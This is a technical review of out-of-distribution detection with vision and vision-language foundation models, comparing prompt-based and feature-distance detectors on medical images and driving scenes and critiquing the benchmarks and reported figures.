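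The way FLAIR learned to describe healthy eyes may be part of the problem. Most of the training datasets had labels but no text, so Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues turned the labels into sentences. One sentence for "no diabetic retinopathy" describes an eye without relevant haemorrhages, microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) or exudates (deposits from leaking vessels). That description also fits many eyes with glaucoma. If retinopathy is the only other class name, such an eye may well be a good match for "healthy".

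The 42.4% on ultra-wide-field images means they scored as slightly more familiar than ordinary retinal photographs. This could be a strength, because many clinics would want FLAIR to accept a wide-field image if it correctly recognises retinopathy in it. Ju and colleagues don't report how accurately FLAIR classified these images, so it's unclear whether accepting them would be safe.

UniMedCLIP detected unfamiliar images better than FLAIR on all three shifts, even though it was a much weaker classifier. Adaloglou and colleagues had found that accurate encoders were also good detectors on everyday photographs. That relationship evidently doesn't hold for class-name scores when there are two diagnoses.

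Ju and colleagues ran further tests with the best classifier in each specialty, UniMedCLIP for chest X-rays and QuiltNet for lung tissue. On new diseases, MCM reached 53.7% with UniMedCLIP and 55.9% with QuiltNet, about the same as with FLAIR. The chest result is the least surprising, because COVID-19 pneumonia is a form of pneumonia, and a model that confidently matches it to the word "pneumonia" is correct.

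Using the largest similarity or the energy score instead didn't solve the problem. On new diseases, these scores reached an AUROC of only 40% to 44% with FLAIR and UniMedCLIP, and QuiltNet's best result was 61%. On photographs, they raised QuiltNet's AUROC from 52% to about 84% but lowered UniMedCLIP's from 63% to about 46%.

### How a photograph can score as more familiar than an X-ray

UniMedCLIP had the worst result, on the chest test. Its AUROC on photographs fell to about 13% when Ju and colleagues replaced the plain class names with one generated caption per class. Guessing would give 50%, so the score does separate photographs from X-rays, but it ranks them backwards. In about 87 of 100 random pairs, it rates the photograph as more familiar than the X-ray. A detector using this score would usually send real patients' X-rays for review before it flagged a photograph uploaded by mistake.

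Reversing the score would raise the AUROC on photographs to 87%, but with the same captions, it would lower UniMedCLIP's AUROC from 68% to 32% on COVID-19 pneumonia and from 80% to 20% on CT scans.

Photographs can score as familiar because, with two prompts, MCM depends only on the gap between the two similarities. If v is the image vector and t₁ and t₂ are the text vectors, all of unit length, the gap is

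|cos(v, t₁) − cos(v, t₂)| = |v · (t₁ − t₂)|

MCM therefore measures how far the image lies from zero along a single direction in feature space, from one text to the other. Suppose a normal X-ray lies at 0.05, one with pneumonia at −0.06, and a photograph of a dog at 0.12. MCM scores the photograph as the most familiar of the three, although it may match both texts badly. Medical training affects where X-rays fall along this direction, but it does nothing to place photographs of dogs near zero. Rewording the texts changes the direction, so such photographs can fall anywhere along it.

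Ju and colleagues observed that some medical models tend to assign all natural images to one class with high confidence. This would be expected if these images all lie far out on the same side.

The original CLIP (which Ju and colleagues call Meta CLIP, though they cite the original CLIP paper) had the opposite pattern. It couldn't tell healthy eyes from retinopathy or normal X-rays from pneumonia, though it reached 76% on lung tissue. Yet it separated photographs from medical images with an AUROC above 99% in all three specialties. Ju and colleagues suggest that CLIP was trained on so few medical images that its features keep them apart from natural ones.

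The single direction also helps explain this. If CLIP places all retinal images far out on the same side, it can't separate diseased eyes from healthy ones, but photographs nearer zero will stand out. Its AUROCs for classification and for detecting new diseases are both 50.00%, which is consistent with CLIP giving nearly every retinal image the same score. Its success in detecting photographs is therefore not evidence that it can recognize the diagnoses. Other prompts might have produced a different result.

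Islam and colleagues found the same weakness on different X-rays. They used normal and pneumonia images as ID data, X-rays with other findings as the semantic shift, children's X-rays as the covariate shift, and a small subset of ImageNet as the far shift. With two prompts, MCM on UniMedCLIP reached 54% on the semantic shift, 47% on the covariate shift and 28% on the far shift. A Mahalanobis distance on the same model's image features, which requires reference images, reached 62%, 99.97% and 100%. The reference images therefore helped only a little with the semantic shift.

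### Hierarchical prompts

Ju and colleagues tried to improve detection by describing each diagnosis in more detail. Their method has four steps:

1. Give GPT-4o, a general language model, the disease, the type of image and the organ.
2. Ask it for captions that add clinical detail, such as the severity of the disease and the appearance of its lesions.
3. Encode the captions with the medical model's text encoder.
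4. Compare each image with them and compute MCM as before.

For diabetic retinopathy, a ladder of prompts built around one of their examples might look like this:

- a retinal photograph showing diabetic retinopathy
- a retinal photograph showing non-proliferative diabetic retinopathy (the stage before new blood vessels grow)
- the same, with microaneurysms
- the same, with microaneurysms in the upper part of the retina

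The idea is that an image of glaucoma may broadly match the label "diabetic retinopathy" but should match few of the specific descriptions. In the published version, the full ladder has five levels for FLAIR, ten for UniMedCLIP and three for QuiltNet. The preprint by Ju and colleagues gives five for all three models, yet reports identical results. Neither version explains how the number was chosen, which matters because picking the best number on the test images would inflate the results.

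Each cell of the table gives the AUROCs, in per cent, of FLAIR on retinas, UniMedCLIP on chest X-rays and QuiltNet on lung tissue, in that order. The last three rows use 50 labelled images per class.

| Method | New diseases | Covariate shift | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM, class names | 53.9 / 53.7 / 55.9 | 42.4 / 75.9 / 39.8 | 76.4 / 62.9 / 51.9 |
| MCM, one level | 61.6 / 67.9 / 48.6 | 65.6 / 79.5 / 40.3 | 52.2 / 13.3 / 69.5 |
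| MCM, full ladder | 66.7 / 71.1 / 63.0 | 87.7 / 82.5 / 37.5 | 82.4 / 35.1 / 59.3 |
| CoOp | 70.3 / 76.4 / 67.2 | 45.6 / 83.5 / 55.6 | 90.4 / 56.2 / 66.4 |
| LoCoOp | 72.6 / 74.5 / 55.6 | 52.3 / 71.2 / 57.2 | 92.1 / 45.7 / 63.1 |
| LoCoOp, full ladder | 74.1 / 77.9 / 69.5 | 62.4 / 82.9 / 49.9 | 88.3 / 44.2 / 66.7 |

The full ladder helped most on ultra-wide-field images, where it raised FLAIR's AUROC from 42.4% to 87.7%. Small lesions take up less of a wide-field image, so captions that mention them may fit it less well. The ladder also raised AUROC on new diseases by 7 to 17 points in all three specialties, but only to between 63% and 71%. UniMedCLIP's AUROC on photographs fell from 63% to 35%. For colon tissue, the extra detail made almost no difference.

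The gains on near shifts haven't held up in other tests. Rai, Di Salvo and colleagues (2026), in *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation*, compared hierarchical prompts with a flat list of generated prompts on MIDOG and on brain MRI. In the brain test, the near shift was CT scans and the far shift was MRI scans of the heart and abdomen. The figures are AUROCs in per cent:

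| Model and test | Near, flat | Near, hierarchical | Far, flat | Far, hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniMedCLIP, MIDOG | 50.5 | 40.5 | 84.3 | 37.4 |
| UniMedCLIP, brain MRI | 55.2 | 25.3 | 8.6 | 27.0 |
| BioMedCLIP, MIDOG | 52.7 | 50.2 | 46.3 | 84.8 |
| BioMedCLIP, brain MRI | 90.4 | 85.7 | 49.0 | 92.9 |

Hierarchical prompts lowered the near-OOD AUROC in all four comparisons, although they improved far-OOD detection in three. The flat prompts already contained more detail than a bare class name, so this doesn't directly contradict Ju and colleagues, but it suggests that the hierarchy itself adds little on near shifts. In the same table, UniMedCLIP with flat prompts scored heart and abdomen scans as more familiar than brain scans in 91% of pairs, an even worse failure on a far shift than the chest test.

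Islam and colleagues also varied the number of prompts. Going from two to eight raised UniMedCLIP's AUROC from 28% to 85% on photographs and from 47% to 78% on children's X-rays, but it stayed at 54% on the other findings. More prompts let the score compare images along more directions. A photograph may lie far out along the direction from "normal" to "pneumonia" but match several descriptions of a normal chest about equally badly. Extra prompts don't help with an X-ray that shows an unlisted disease, because it looks like an X-ray in every respect that the captions mention.

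Class names are close to useless in principle for OOD detection on MIDOG, because its ID data has only one class for the model. Islam and colleagues described that class with ten synonymous prompts, so MCM measures whether one synonym fits an image much better than the other nine, which has little to do with whether the tissue is familiar. MCM's near-OOD AUROCs were 47% with UniMedCLIP and 40% with BioMedCLIP, whereas the Mahalanobis distance on the same models' image features reached 80% and 73%.

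### What a few labelled images add

With 50 labelled images per class, CoOp raised the AUROC for detecting new diseases by 16 points with FLAIR, 23 with UniMedCLIP and 11 with QuiltNet. The resulting AUROCs were between 67% and 76%, clearly better than guessing but still poor for a clinical warning system.

Far fewer images may be enough to get most of this benefit. Ju and colleagues repeated the test of FLAIR with LoCoOp and hierarchical prompts, using between 10 and 50 images per class. The AUROC on new diseases was 73.5% with 10 images per class and 74.1% with 50. The extra images helped more with photographs, where the AUROC rose from 84.1% to 88.3%. Ten images per class is 20 labelled photographs in total, which is a small number for an eye clinic to provide.

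Using image regions as examples of OOD content, as LoCoOp does, did not reliably help. LoCoOp scored 2 points higher than CoOp on new eye diseases, but 2 points lower on COVID-19 pneumonia and 12 points lower on squamous cell carcinoma. This fits the earlier concern that these regions often show normal tissue.

Ju and colleagues' claim that few-shot tuning helps almost all the methods is fair for new diseases but not for photographs on the chest test, where CoOp and LoCoOp both did worse than plain MCM. HGCLIP, another tuning method, barely improved FLAIR's detection of new diseases (54.5%) and reduced its AUROC on photographs from 76% to 57%.

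### Objections to the benchmark

MICCAI, the medical-imaging conference that accepted the paper, published the reviews. One reviewer objected that the benchmark has few specialties and classes, that no outside expert had checked how realistic or difficult the shifts are, and that ImageNet photographs may not resemble what a deployed system receives. The reviewer also noted that the gains from hierarchical prompts were inconsistent. Ju and colleagues replied that they had consulted medical experts when choosing the shifts and had included the photographs mainly for completeness. They attributed the uneven gains to the models' specialised pretraining.

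The choice of specialties seems defensible, since the benchmark needed fields with public vision-language models. The use of only two ID classes is a more serious limitation, because it reduces MCM to the single direction described above. Results might be quite different in a clinic with ten diagnoses.

A senior reviewer, who recommended acceptance, thought the paper somewhat overstated its novelty and asked for comparisons with established OOD detectors. The benchmark includes no detector that measures distance from ID images, so its results can't show whether the models fail to represent glaucoma or whether comparing images with class names fails to reveal it.

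The paper's reported numbers are also inconsistent. Its bar chart appears to give QuiltNet AUROCs of 74%, 32% and 69% on the three shifts, while the main table gives 56%, 40% and 52% for the same score. The table's figures for UniMedCLIP on chest X-rays match the bars that seem to belong to MedCLIP. FLAIR's figures agree in the chart and the table, so the retinal results are the most dependable. The paper also names a fourth dataset, of skin lesions, but reports no results for it.

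### Training on all the ID images

Later methods keep the class names but train on the whole labelled ID set, so they no longer suit a clinic that has only a list of diagnoses. Lai, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start from general CLIP rather than a medical model. They argue that a single vector for the whole image misses small lesions, and that background regions are too easy to serve as practice examples of unknown disease. Their method, HVL, works as follows:

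1. Enlarge the image to two and four times its size, and cut the enlarged versions into 4 and 16 patches.
2. Encode the whole image and all the patches, and add to each patch's vector some of the vector of the larger area around it.
3. Compare the vectors with the class names, ignoring patches that match all classes about equally, since these probably show normal tissue.
4. Find small patches that match no class clearly although the larger patch around them does. These probably lie at the edge of a lesion.
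5. Train the model to be as uncertain as possible about these edge patches while it learns to classify the ID images.

For a new image, HVL averages each class's probability across the three scales and uses the largest average as its familiarity score. All three test sets hold out classes from the same collection, so the shifts are fairly near. The table compares HVL with LoCoOp and ViM, which here uses a vision transformer fine-tuned without text. Each cell gives AUROC and FPR95 in per cent.

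| Test | HVL | LoCoOp | ViM, no text |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCT-CRC, bowel tissue | 91.0 / 37.6 | 85.6 / 54.4 | 88.2 / 54.3 |
| ISIC-4, four kinds of skin lesion | 85.8 / 56.1 | 83.2 / 69.0 | 84.2 / 65.1 |
| Skin40, 40 skin diseases | 73.3 / 74.5 | 68.0 / 85.0 | 70.7 / 77.2 |

HVL was the best method on every test, but it still accepted three out of four images of unknown skin diseases on Skin40. ViM was better on average than the four text-based methods other than HVL, so the text doesn't seem to be the main source of HVL's success. Experiments that removed parts of HVL support this. On bowel tissue, combining the scales raised the AUROC from 80% to 87% before any training on edge patches. Choosing edge patches instead of background made a difference of only one to two points across the three tests.

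HVL's 86% on ISIC-4 isn't directly comparable with the 59% that Di Salvo and colleagues got on skin lesions with frozen features. Moles and melanomas were the OOD images in their test but are among the ID classes here, and HVL also learned from labels. One MICCAI reviewer of the paper by Lai and colleagues pointed out that the test images mostly show clear, centred lesions. Finding the edge of a lesion could be much harder if its outline is faint or irregular.

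Yue, Treanor and colleagues (2026), in *DBMF*, combined text and image distances for endoscopy, in which a camera films the inside of the digestive tract. The ID images show healthy tissue and anatomical landmarks, and the OOD images show disease or treatment. DBMF has two branches. The text branch learns to match each image with a prompt such as "a photo of normal" followed by the class name, and also pushes the text vectors of different classes apart. For an image whose best match is class k, its score is

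S_text = (sum of the similarities to all other classes) − s_k

The image branch trains a classifier and computes the Mahalanobis distance on its features. DBMF then puts both scores on the same scale and adds them, giving the image score one to three times as much weight. With DeiT, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, the AUROCs and FPR95 values were as follows:

| Score | Kvasir-v2 (3 ID classes) | GastroVision (11 ID classes) |
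|---|---|---|
| Text branch | 92.3 / 34.5 | 82.1 / 64.0 |
| Image branch | 92.1 / 22.9 | 82.5 / 60.5 |
| Both (DBMF) | 94.6 / 18.4 | 85.8 / 51.9 |
| Separate Mahalanobis baseline | 94.5 / 21.9 | 75.7 / 81.4 |

Adding text to the image branch raised AUROC by two to three points. On Kvasir-v2, however, the separate Mahalanobis baseline matched the full method without using text. Yue and colleagues took the baseline figures from an earlier paper, so differences in training may explain part of the larger gap on GastroVision. The OOD images in both sets also include treatments such as polyp removal, which may be easier to detect than disease alone because instruments may be visible. Even so, DBMF classified just over half of the OOD images in GastroVision as normal.

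## Do encoders trained on medical images detect novelty better than general ones?

There is no clear evidence that encoders trained on medical images detect novelty better than general ones. Pathology encoders have produced some of the best near-shift results in medicine, but the study that reports them didn't test a general encoder. A fair comparison would run the same detector on the same images and change only the encoder. The vision-language models that Ju and colleagues compared also differed in how they encode text, so their results don't isolate the effect of the image encoder. Pathology is the best field for a fair comparison because it has large specialist encoders and a test that grades shifts by distance.

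### How ZIO scores a whole slide

A scanned pathology slide can contain billions of pixels, so most encoders process it in small patches. Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026) proposed ZIO (Zero-Shot-Informed One-Shot) in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*. ZIO compares a slide with both a written diagnosis and one example slide. They used TITAN and CONCH, two vision-language models trained on tissue images and text. TITAN produces one vector for a whole slide, while CONCH produces one for each patch.

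With TITAN, the method has four steps:

1. For each ID class c, encode sentences such as "the pathology image shows lung adenocarcinoma", using several synonyms and wordings. Their average, scaled to unit length, is the text prototype t_c.
2. Encode one slide of that class to get the visual prototype v_c, also of unit length.
3. Average the two and scale the result to unit length: w_c = (v_c + t_c)/‖v_c + t_c‖.
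4. Compare a new slide's vector z with each class and keep the best match: S(z) = −max over c of cos(z, w_c).

The last step is to compute the maximum logit score (MaxLogit). Unlike MCM, MaxLogit keeps the overall level of similarity, which should help here because the main test has only two classes.

Because ZIO averages the text and image prototypes of each class, a slide counts as less novel when it matches both prototypes of the same class. Suppose slide A has similarities of 0.5 to the text and 0.7 to the example image for adenocarcinoma, and 0.3 and 0.4 for squamous cell carcinoma. Slide B has the same similarities, but with the two text values swapped. A detector that took the best text match and the best image match separately would score the slides equally, since both have maxima of 0.5 and 0.7. ZIO adds the two similarities within each class and divides by the length of the summed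 prototypes. If that length is the same for both classes, A's best total is 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2 and B's is 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.0, so ZIO scores B as more novel.

CONCH needs an extra step because the tumour may fill only a small part of a slide. ZIO picks the ten patches of the example slide that best match the text prototype and averages only those. For a new slide, it averages the ten highest patch similarities for each class and takes the larger average. Like GL-MCM, this method can miss an unknown disease in one part of a slide if another part shows familiar tissue.

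### From a different stain to a rare cancer

The ID slides show the two most common lung cancers, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, in the standard pink and purple stain. The very far slides have a different stain that marks particular proteins. The far slides show brain, skin and womb cancers. The near slides show breast, colon and pancreatic cancers, which form gland-like structures much as lung adenocarcinoma does. The very near slides also show lung tissue.

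These are the AUROCs with TITAN, in per cent. The far and near rows average four and eight test sets.

| Shift | OOD slides | Text only | Image only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very far | Different stain | 99.96 | 97.10 | 99.96 |
| Far | Brain, skin and womb cancers | 93.0 | 93.9 | 96.5 |
| Near | Breast, colon and pancreatic cancers | 92.7 | 94.4 | 96.8 |
| Very near | Non-cancerous lung changes | – | – | 97.6 |
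| Very near | Lung conditions that mimic cancer | – | – | 97.3 |
| Very near | Rare lung cancers | – | – | 87.0 |

The combined prototypes did no worse on near shifts than on far ones, accepting 18% of the near slides and 20% of the far slides at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID slides. The way shifts were labelled near or far may partly explain this. Womb cancer counts as far but had a lower AUROC (93.7%) than any of the near sets, and most cancers of the womb lining are themselves adenocarcinomas. Only the rare lung cancers were clearly harder, and they are also the case where the detector has to distinguish between cancers of the same organ.

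Neither kind of prototype was consistently better alone. The visual prototype's performance depends heavily on the choice of slide. Over 30 random choices, its AUROC on one set of breast cancers had a standard deviation of 8 points, which fell to 3 when Kahya and colleagues added the text.

Text-only detection can also fail on a very large shift. In the reversed stain test, with protein-stained slides as ID and standard brain cancer slides as OOD, the text-only AUROC with TITAN was 15% on the largest set. The image-only prototype reached 99.97% and the combination 99.6%. The same kind of failure occurred when photographs scored as more familiar than chest X-rays, but in the stain test a single example slide was enough to prevent it.

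CONCH was weaker on near shifts than on far ones. With image and text combined, its AUROC averaged 97% on the far sets and 91% on the near ones. With images only, the average fell from 90% to 82%. On colon cancers from the same consortium as the ID slides, CONCH accepted 96% of the slides as ID using text alone and 80% using the combination. Using 50 example slides per class instead of one raised the combined near average by only about three points.

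### The disease or the laboratory

The ID and OOD slides often come from different collections, so a detector could succeed by recognising how a laboratory prepares its slides. Pathology encoders retain this information. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, found robustness problems in all 20 models they tested, and could usually identify a patch's medical centre from its features.

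ZIO's results allow a rough check of whether the detector relies on differences between laboratories, because the same cancers appear in several collections. The ID slides for this test come from CPTAC, a cancer research consortium. A detector that relied on those differences should do worst on OOD slides that also come from CPTAC. The table gives combined AUROCs in per cent.

| OOD cancer | Encoder | CPTAC | TCGA | PLCO |
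|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | TITAN | 95.1 | 95.5 | 95.7 |
| Colon | TITAN | 98.7 | 96.7 | 98.8 |
| Pancreas | TITAN | 96.6 | 97.2 | – |
| Breast | CONCH | 86.6 | 90.1 | 96.4 |
| Colon | CONCH | 81.2 | 91.7 | 96.3 |
| Pancreas | CONCH | 96.5 | 88.8 | – |

TITAN's results hardly depend on which collection the slides come from, which suggests that it detects the cancers themselves. CONCH's results do depend on the collection for breast and colon, though not for pancreas, so it may be partly detecting the collection in those two cases. These results fit *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft-tissue tumours in which patch-level features kept some trace of the scanner and TITAN's slide-level features varied less. The check isn't conclusive, because a consortium collects slides from many hospitals.

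The very near lung tests are harder to interpret. Their ID slides come from TCGA, a large cancer archive, while all the non-cancerous slides come from GTEx, a project that collects tissue from deceased donors. Some of the 97% may therefore reflect how GTEx obtained and prepared its tissue. A useful control would check whether ordinary lung cancers from a third collection are classified as ID, but Kahya and colleagues don't report one.

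Their test on brain tumours avoids much of this problem because all the slides come from one collection, EBRAINS. Seven rare tumour types were the ID classes and the other 118 types were OOD. The combined AUROC was 92.6% with TITAN but only 75% with CONCH. With TITAN, the combined detector accepted 28% of the OOD slides, compared with 35% for the image-only prototypes and 46% for the text-only ones. This is probably the strongest near-shift result here for a detector that needs so few reference images, but the detector still missed more than a quarter of the unfamiliar tumour slides.

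### The 40 baselines

Kahya and colleagues report that ZIO beat 40 other detectors on average, and that all of them received the same TITAN or CONCH features. But the researchers applied most of the baselines to a ResNet-18 classifier trained on features from 1,293 lung cancer slides, rather than to the features directly. For CONCH, they also trained a network to combine the patches into one vector. They chose ResNet-18 because many of the detectors were designed for such networks and need access to their inner layers.

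This choice probably worsened the distance scores. A ResNet's filters combine neighbouring entries, which makes sense for pixels but not for a feature vector, whose entries have no meaningful order. Training the network to separate two cancers also encourages it to discard other information, and fine-tuning may have had the same effect on OpenMIBOOD.

With TITAN's features, nearest neighbours had an average AUROC of 79% on five far and near out-of-distribution sets, while comparing the features directly with a single visual prototype per class averaged 95%. The Mahalanobis distance was the best of the baselines shown on these sets, at 94%, but it accepted 53% of the slides with a different stain as in-distribution, even though anyone can see the difference.

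ZIO averaged 97% on the same five sets. Much of its lead over the baselines may therefore come from leaving the encoder's features unchanged, and less from combining text with images. A Mahalanobis distance computed directly on the TITAN features of all 1,293 slides would be a much more informative baseline.

### Reconstruction in pathology

Before foundation models, many pathology detectors learned to reconstruct images of normal tissue and counted any image they reconstructed poorly as novel. *Diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection in digital pathology* (2024) reports AUROCs of up to 94% and 87% on two patch-level tasks with this approach. According to *Quantitative benchmarking of anomaly detection methods in digital pathology images*, pixel reconstruction errors are too sensitive to edges and background and can miss changes in what the image shows.

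Pocevičiūtė, Ding and colleagues asked in the title of a 2025 study in *Computers in Biology and Medicine* whether foundation models bring the end of reconstruction. According to Kahya and colleagues, the study showed that existing pathology detectors don't generalise well to data from outside cohorts. That is a reason to retest any detector at each new hospital, but it doesn't show whether foundation models work better than reconstruction.

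The two approaches can also be combined, as in MaRS, by reconstructing an encoder's features instead of the pixels. In *Using variational autoencoders for out of distribution detection*, Sáez-Maldonado, García and colleagues (2025) built such a detector for whole slides. With lymph nodes from breast cancer patients as the ID set, its AUROC was 100% on prostate tissue and 97% on lymph nodes with lymphoma. The second result is more impressive because the organ is the same, although the lymphoma slides come from a different dataset. The researchers stress that extracting the features with a foundation model was important.

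Specialist features have also worked well in ultrasound. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Point-of-Care Ultrasound Breast Imaging Using Variational Autoencoders*, Åström and Karlsson (2025) got their best results with an existing ultrasound foundation model, reaching AUROCs of 98.7%, 99.8% and 88.2% on three OOD sets.

### Changing only the pretraining

An older study, *Are We Ready for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology?* (Oh, Falahkheirkhah and Bhargava, 2024), tested the effect of pretraining more directly. The researchers fine-tuned networks with different pretraining on the same tissue images, then tested each network on held-out classes. The images came from BreakHis, which has eight types of breast tumour, and NCT-CRC, which has nine types of bowel tissue. Known and unknown classes come from the same dataset, so differences between hospitals should matter less than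 in ZIO's main tests.

The table gives classification accuracy and then AUROC, both in per cent. The AUROC is for ViM, the score that did best overall on new classes. SwAV and Barlow Twins are self-supervised methods, here trained on 19 million tissue patches.

| Network | Pretraining | BreakHis | NCT-CRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 43.8 / 48.6 | 93.8 / 84.4 |
| ResNet-50 | Pathology, SwAV | 96.6 / 86.4 | 95.8 / 88.6 |
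| ResNet-50 | Pathology, Barlow Twins | 94.9 / 81.1 | 96.2 / 91.4 |
| Vision transformer | ImageNet | 95.1 / 79.0 | 97.2 / 87.2 |
| Vision transformer | CLIP | 56.9 / 65.1 | 93.9 / 79.8 |
| Vision transformer | BiomedCLIP | 95.5 / 80.8 | 96.5 / 83.4 |
| Vision transformer | QuiltNet | 60.2 / 66.1 | 95.0 / 82.3 |

On BreakHis, the ResNet-50 pretrained on pathology images had an AUROC 38 points higher than the one pretrained on ImageNet, but the ImageNet version had failed to learn the task. Its accuracy was 44%, compared with 73% for the same network without any pretraining. The transformer pretrained on ImageNet did learn the task, so the training settings may have been a poor fit for the ResNet. The AUROC gap is therefore weak evidence about whether ImageNet features can reveal a new tumour.

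Among the networks that learned their task well, the differences are smaller, and neither medical nor general pretraining is consistently better. BiomedCLIP was two points better than ImageNet on BreakHis and four points worse on NCT-CRC. QuiltNet, which specialises in tissue, did worse than both on each dataset. With ResNet-50 on NCT-CRC, both pathology methods in the table beat ImageNet by four to seven points using ViM, but ImageNet did better than both using maximum softmax.

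Oh and colleagues conclude that pathology pretraining is the safer choice, although its effects are hard to predict. Their conclusion seems reasonable for fine-tuning a ResNet, but it doesn't directly apply to frozen encoders, because fine-tuning changes the features and the general models in the study don't include DINOv2 or anything newer.

### General and medical encoders on the same tissue

The closest thing to a matched test of frozen features is a comparison of three earlier papers. Each applied a version of the Mahalanobis distance to the near shifts of MIDOG, the benchmark of dividing cells.

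| Frozen encoder | Pretraining images | Near AUROC | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | General | 88.1% | Bolluyt and Comaniciu |
| MetaCLIP2 | General | 87.8% | Bolluyt and Comaniciu |
| ViT-S | General | 83.8% | Di Salvo and colleagues |
| SigLIP2 | General | 80.8% | Bolluyt and Comaniciu |
| UniMedCLIP | Medical, several types | 80% | Islam and colleagues |
| BiomedCLIP | Biomedical articles | 73% | Islam and colleagues |

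All four general encoders did at least as well as the two medical ones. The papers use different test splits and compute the distance slightly differently, so the gap of less than a point between SigLIP2 and UniMedCLIP is too small to be meaningful. The 15-point gap between CLIP and BiomedCLIP is harder to attribute to those differences. At the least, medical pretraining does not guarantee better detection.

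This comparison may still be unfair to the medical encoders. Most of MIDOG's near sets also involve a different scanner or staining procedure, so an encoder more sensitive to these differences gets a higher score. If medical training makes features more stable across scanners, it could lower the AUROC on MIDOG while making the detector more useful in a hospital. The table also lacks a large pathology encoder, such as TITAN or CONCH.

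Outside pathology, RAD-DINO and RETFound are natural candidates for a matched test. RAD-DINO is a chest X-ray encoder built with DINOv2's training method, and RETFound is an encoder for retinal images. Their developers evaluated them mainly on tasks such as recognising known diseases, which is weak evidence of how well they detect unknown ones. FLAIR, for example, classified retinopathy very well but hardly detected glaucoma at all when detection used class names. Oh and colleagues also warn against using accuracy to choose between networks that are within a point of each other. Di Salvo and colleagues measured detection on X-rays and skin lesions, but they compared only general encoders.

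A hospital that already has a general encoder therefore has little reason to replace it with a medical one before testing both on its own images. For pathology, much of the missing comparison would be easy to run, because ZIO's visual prototypes don't need text. Researchers could average DINOv2's patch features over each slide and compare the results with CONCH's, testing both on the EBRAINS tumours so that differences between collections don't affect the result.

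## Do foundation-model features flag unfamiliar driving scenes?

Monitors built on general encoders work very well when the whole scene changes. With German streets as the reference, most flag nearly every Indian street as unfamiliar. They are much less reliable when the street looks normal apart from thin fog or a lost piece of cargo. The main evidence comes from Keser and colleagues, who compared 19 encoders on 12 sets of driving images.

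### One score per camera frame

Keser and colleagues fit a density model to the features of the Cityscapes images used to train the perception system. Their monitor flags a camera frame if its features fit the model poorly. It gives each frame a single score, which doesn't show where the problem is. They preferred this to marking unfamiliar pixels because pixel-level methods raise many false alarms.

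The 19 encoders are eight versions of CLIP's image encoder, five of DINO, four of DINOv2 and two of Grounding DINO. Keser and colleagues combined each with five of the scores described earlier: average similarity to the reference images, similarity to their mean, a one-class SVM, a Gaussian mixture and a normalizing flow. The test images cover three kinds of shift:

- **Content and look:** the Indian Driving Dataset, and the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, which combines unknown objects with unfamiliar roads and weather.
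- **Look only:** Cityscapes images with synthetic fog, lens flare or raindrops on the lens, and real fog, night, rain and snow from the ACDC dataset. For ACDC, the monitor uses that dataset's own clear-weather images as its reference.
- **Content only:** real obstacles from Lost and Found, and Bravo-Synobj, a set of Cityscapes images into which a generative model has painted new objects.

### Results from far to near

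The table gives FPR95, the percentage of OOD images accepted as normal, for one encoder from each family, each used with the normalizing flow.

| OOD images | CLIP RN50x64 | DINO ViT-B/8 | DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | Grounding DINO Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian streets | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Heavy synthetic fog | 21 | 9 | 70 | 0 |
| Light synthetic fog | 67 | 52 | 88 | 36 |
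| Synthetic raindrops | 4 | 0 | 37 | 0 |
| Synthetic lens flare | 47 | 33 | 80 | 5 |
| Real fog | 4 | 35 | 59 | 8 |
| Real night | 23 | 27 | 39 | 2 |
| Real rain | 22 | 58 | 67 | 35 |
| Real snow | 3 | 34 | 38 | 4 |
| Inserted objects | 43 | 65 | 63 | 2 |
| Real obstacles | 37 | 59 | 54 | 16 |

Keser and colleagues expected combined shifts to be easy to detect, since two changes take an image further from the reference data than one. But the unknown objects probably add little to that distance. DINOv2 missed 54% of the obstacles on German streets but only 1% of the SegmentMeIfYouCan images, which also show obstacles. The unfamiliar surroundings must account for most of the difference, so the monitor would presumably flag the SegmentMeIfYouCan roads even without the obstacles.

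Synthetic fog is a cleaner test because the streets are the same with and without it. The best combination, Grounding DINO with a normalizing flow, detected heavy fog easily but failed to flag 36% of the lightly fogged images. DINOv2 missed most images at both fog strengths, perhaps because its training rewards features that stay the same under such changes. A larger model didn't help on real fog, where, with the same flow, the smallest DINOv2 missed 24% of images and the largest missed 46%.

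DINOv3 may have the same weakness. *The Constant Eye* (2026) compared DINOv3's features for one driving scene rendered in several visual styles and found that they hardly changed. This suited the paper's goal of a driving system that plans the same route in any weather, but a fog monitor needs features that change in fog. The comparison relied on plots, however, and a density model might still detect differences too small to see in them.

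Grounding DINO was much worse at flagging real rain than synthetic raindrops. Keser and colleagues explain that ACDC's rain images mostly show wet roads after the rain has stopped, while the synthetic drops sit on the lens and distort the picture. A wet road is a fairly near shift, and whether a monitor should flag it depends on whether the car's perception system can handle it.

### Obstacles and inserted objects

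For new objects, the best FPR95 was 16% on real obstacles and 2% on inserted ones. Both figures may be too optimistic.

The Lost and Found images come from German cities and look much like Cityscapes, but they show different streets. A monitor could therefore flag some of them because of the location instead of the obstacle. Scoring the same streets without the obstacles would control for this, but Keser and colleagues don't report doing so.

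The inserted objects avoid this problem because the scenes come from Cityscapes itself, but the generative model may leave traces in the image that an encoder can detect. Grounding DINO with the flow had an FPR95 of 5% or less on artificially altered images, apart from those with light fog, compared with 16% on real obstacles and 35% on wet roads. This pattern suggests that the monitor may partly be detecting the editing. A good control would be to paint in an ordinary car and check that the monitor does not flag it. Until someone does this, the 16% is the better guide to how well the monitor would detect unexpected objects on real roads.

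CLIP had the opposite pattern. With a Gaussian mixture, its largest ResNet accepted as familiar 23% of the images with real obstacles and 53% of those with inserted objects, even though its AUROC was 94% on both. About half of the images with inserted objects evidently had lower novelty scores than the most unusual 5% of Cityscapes streets.

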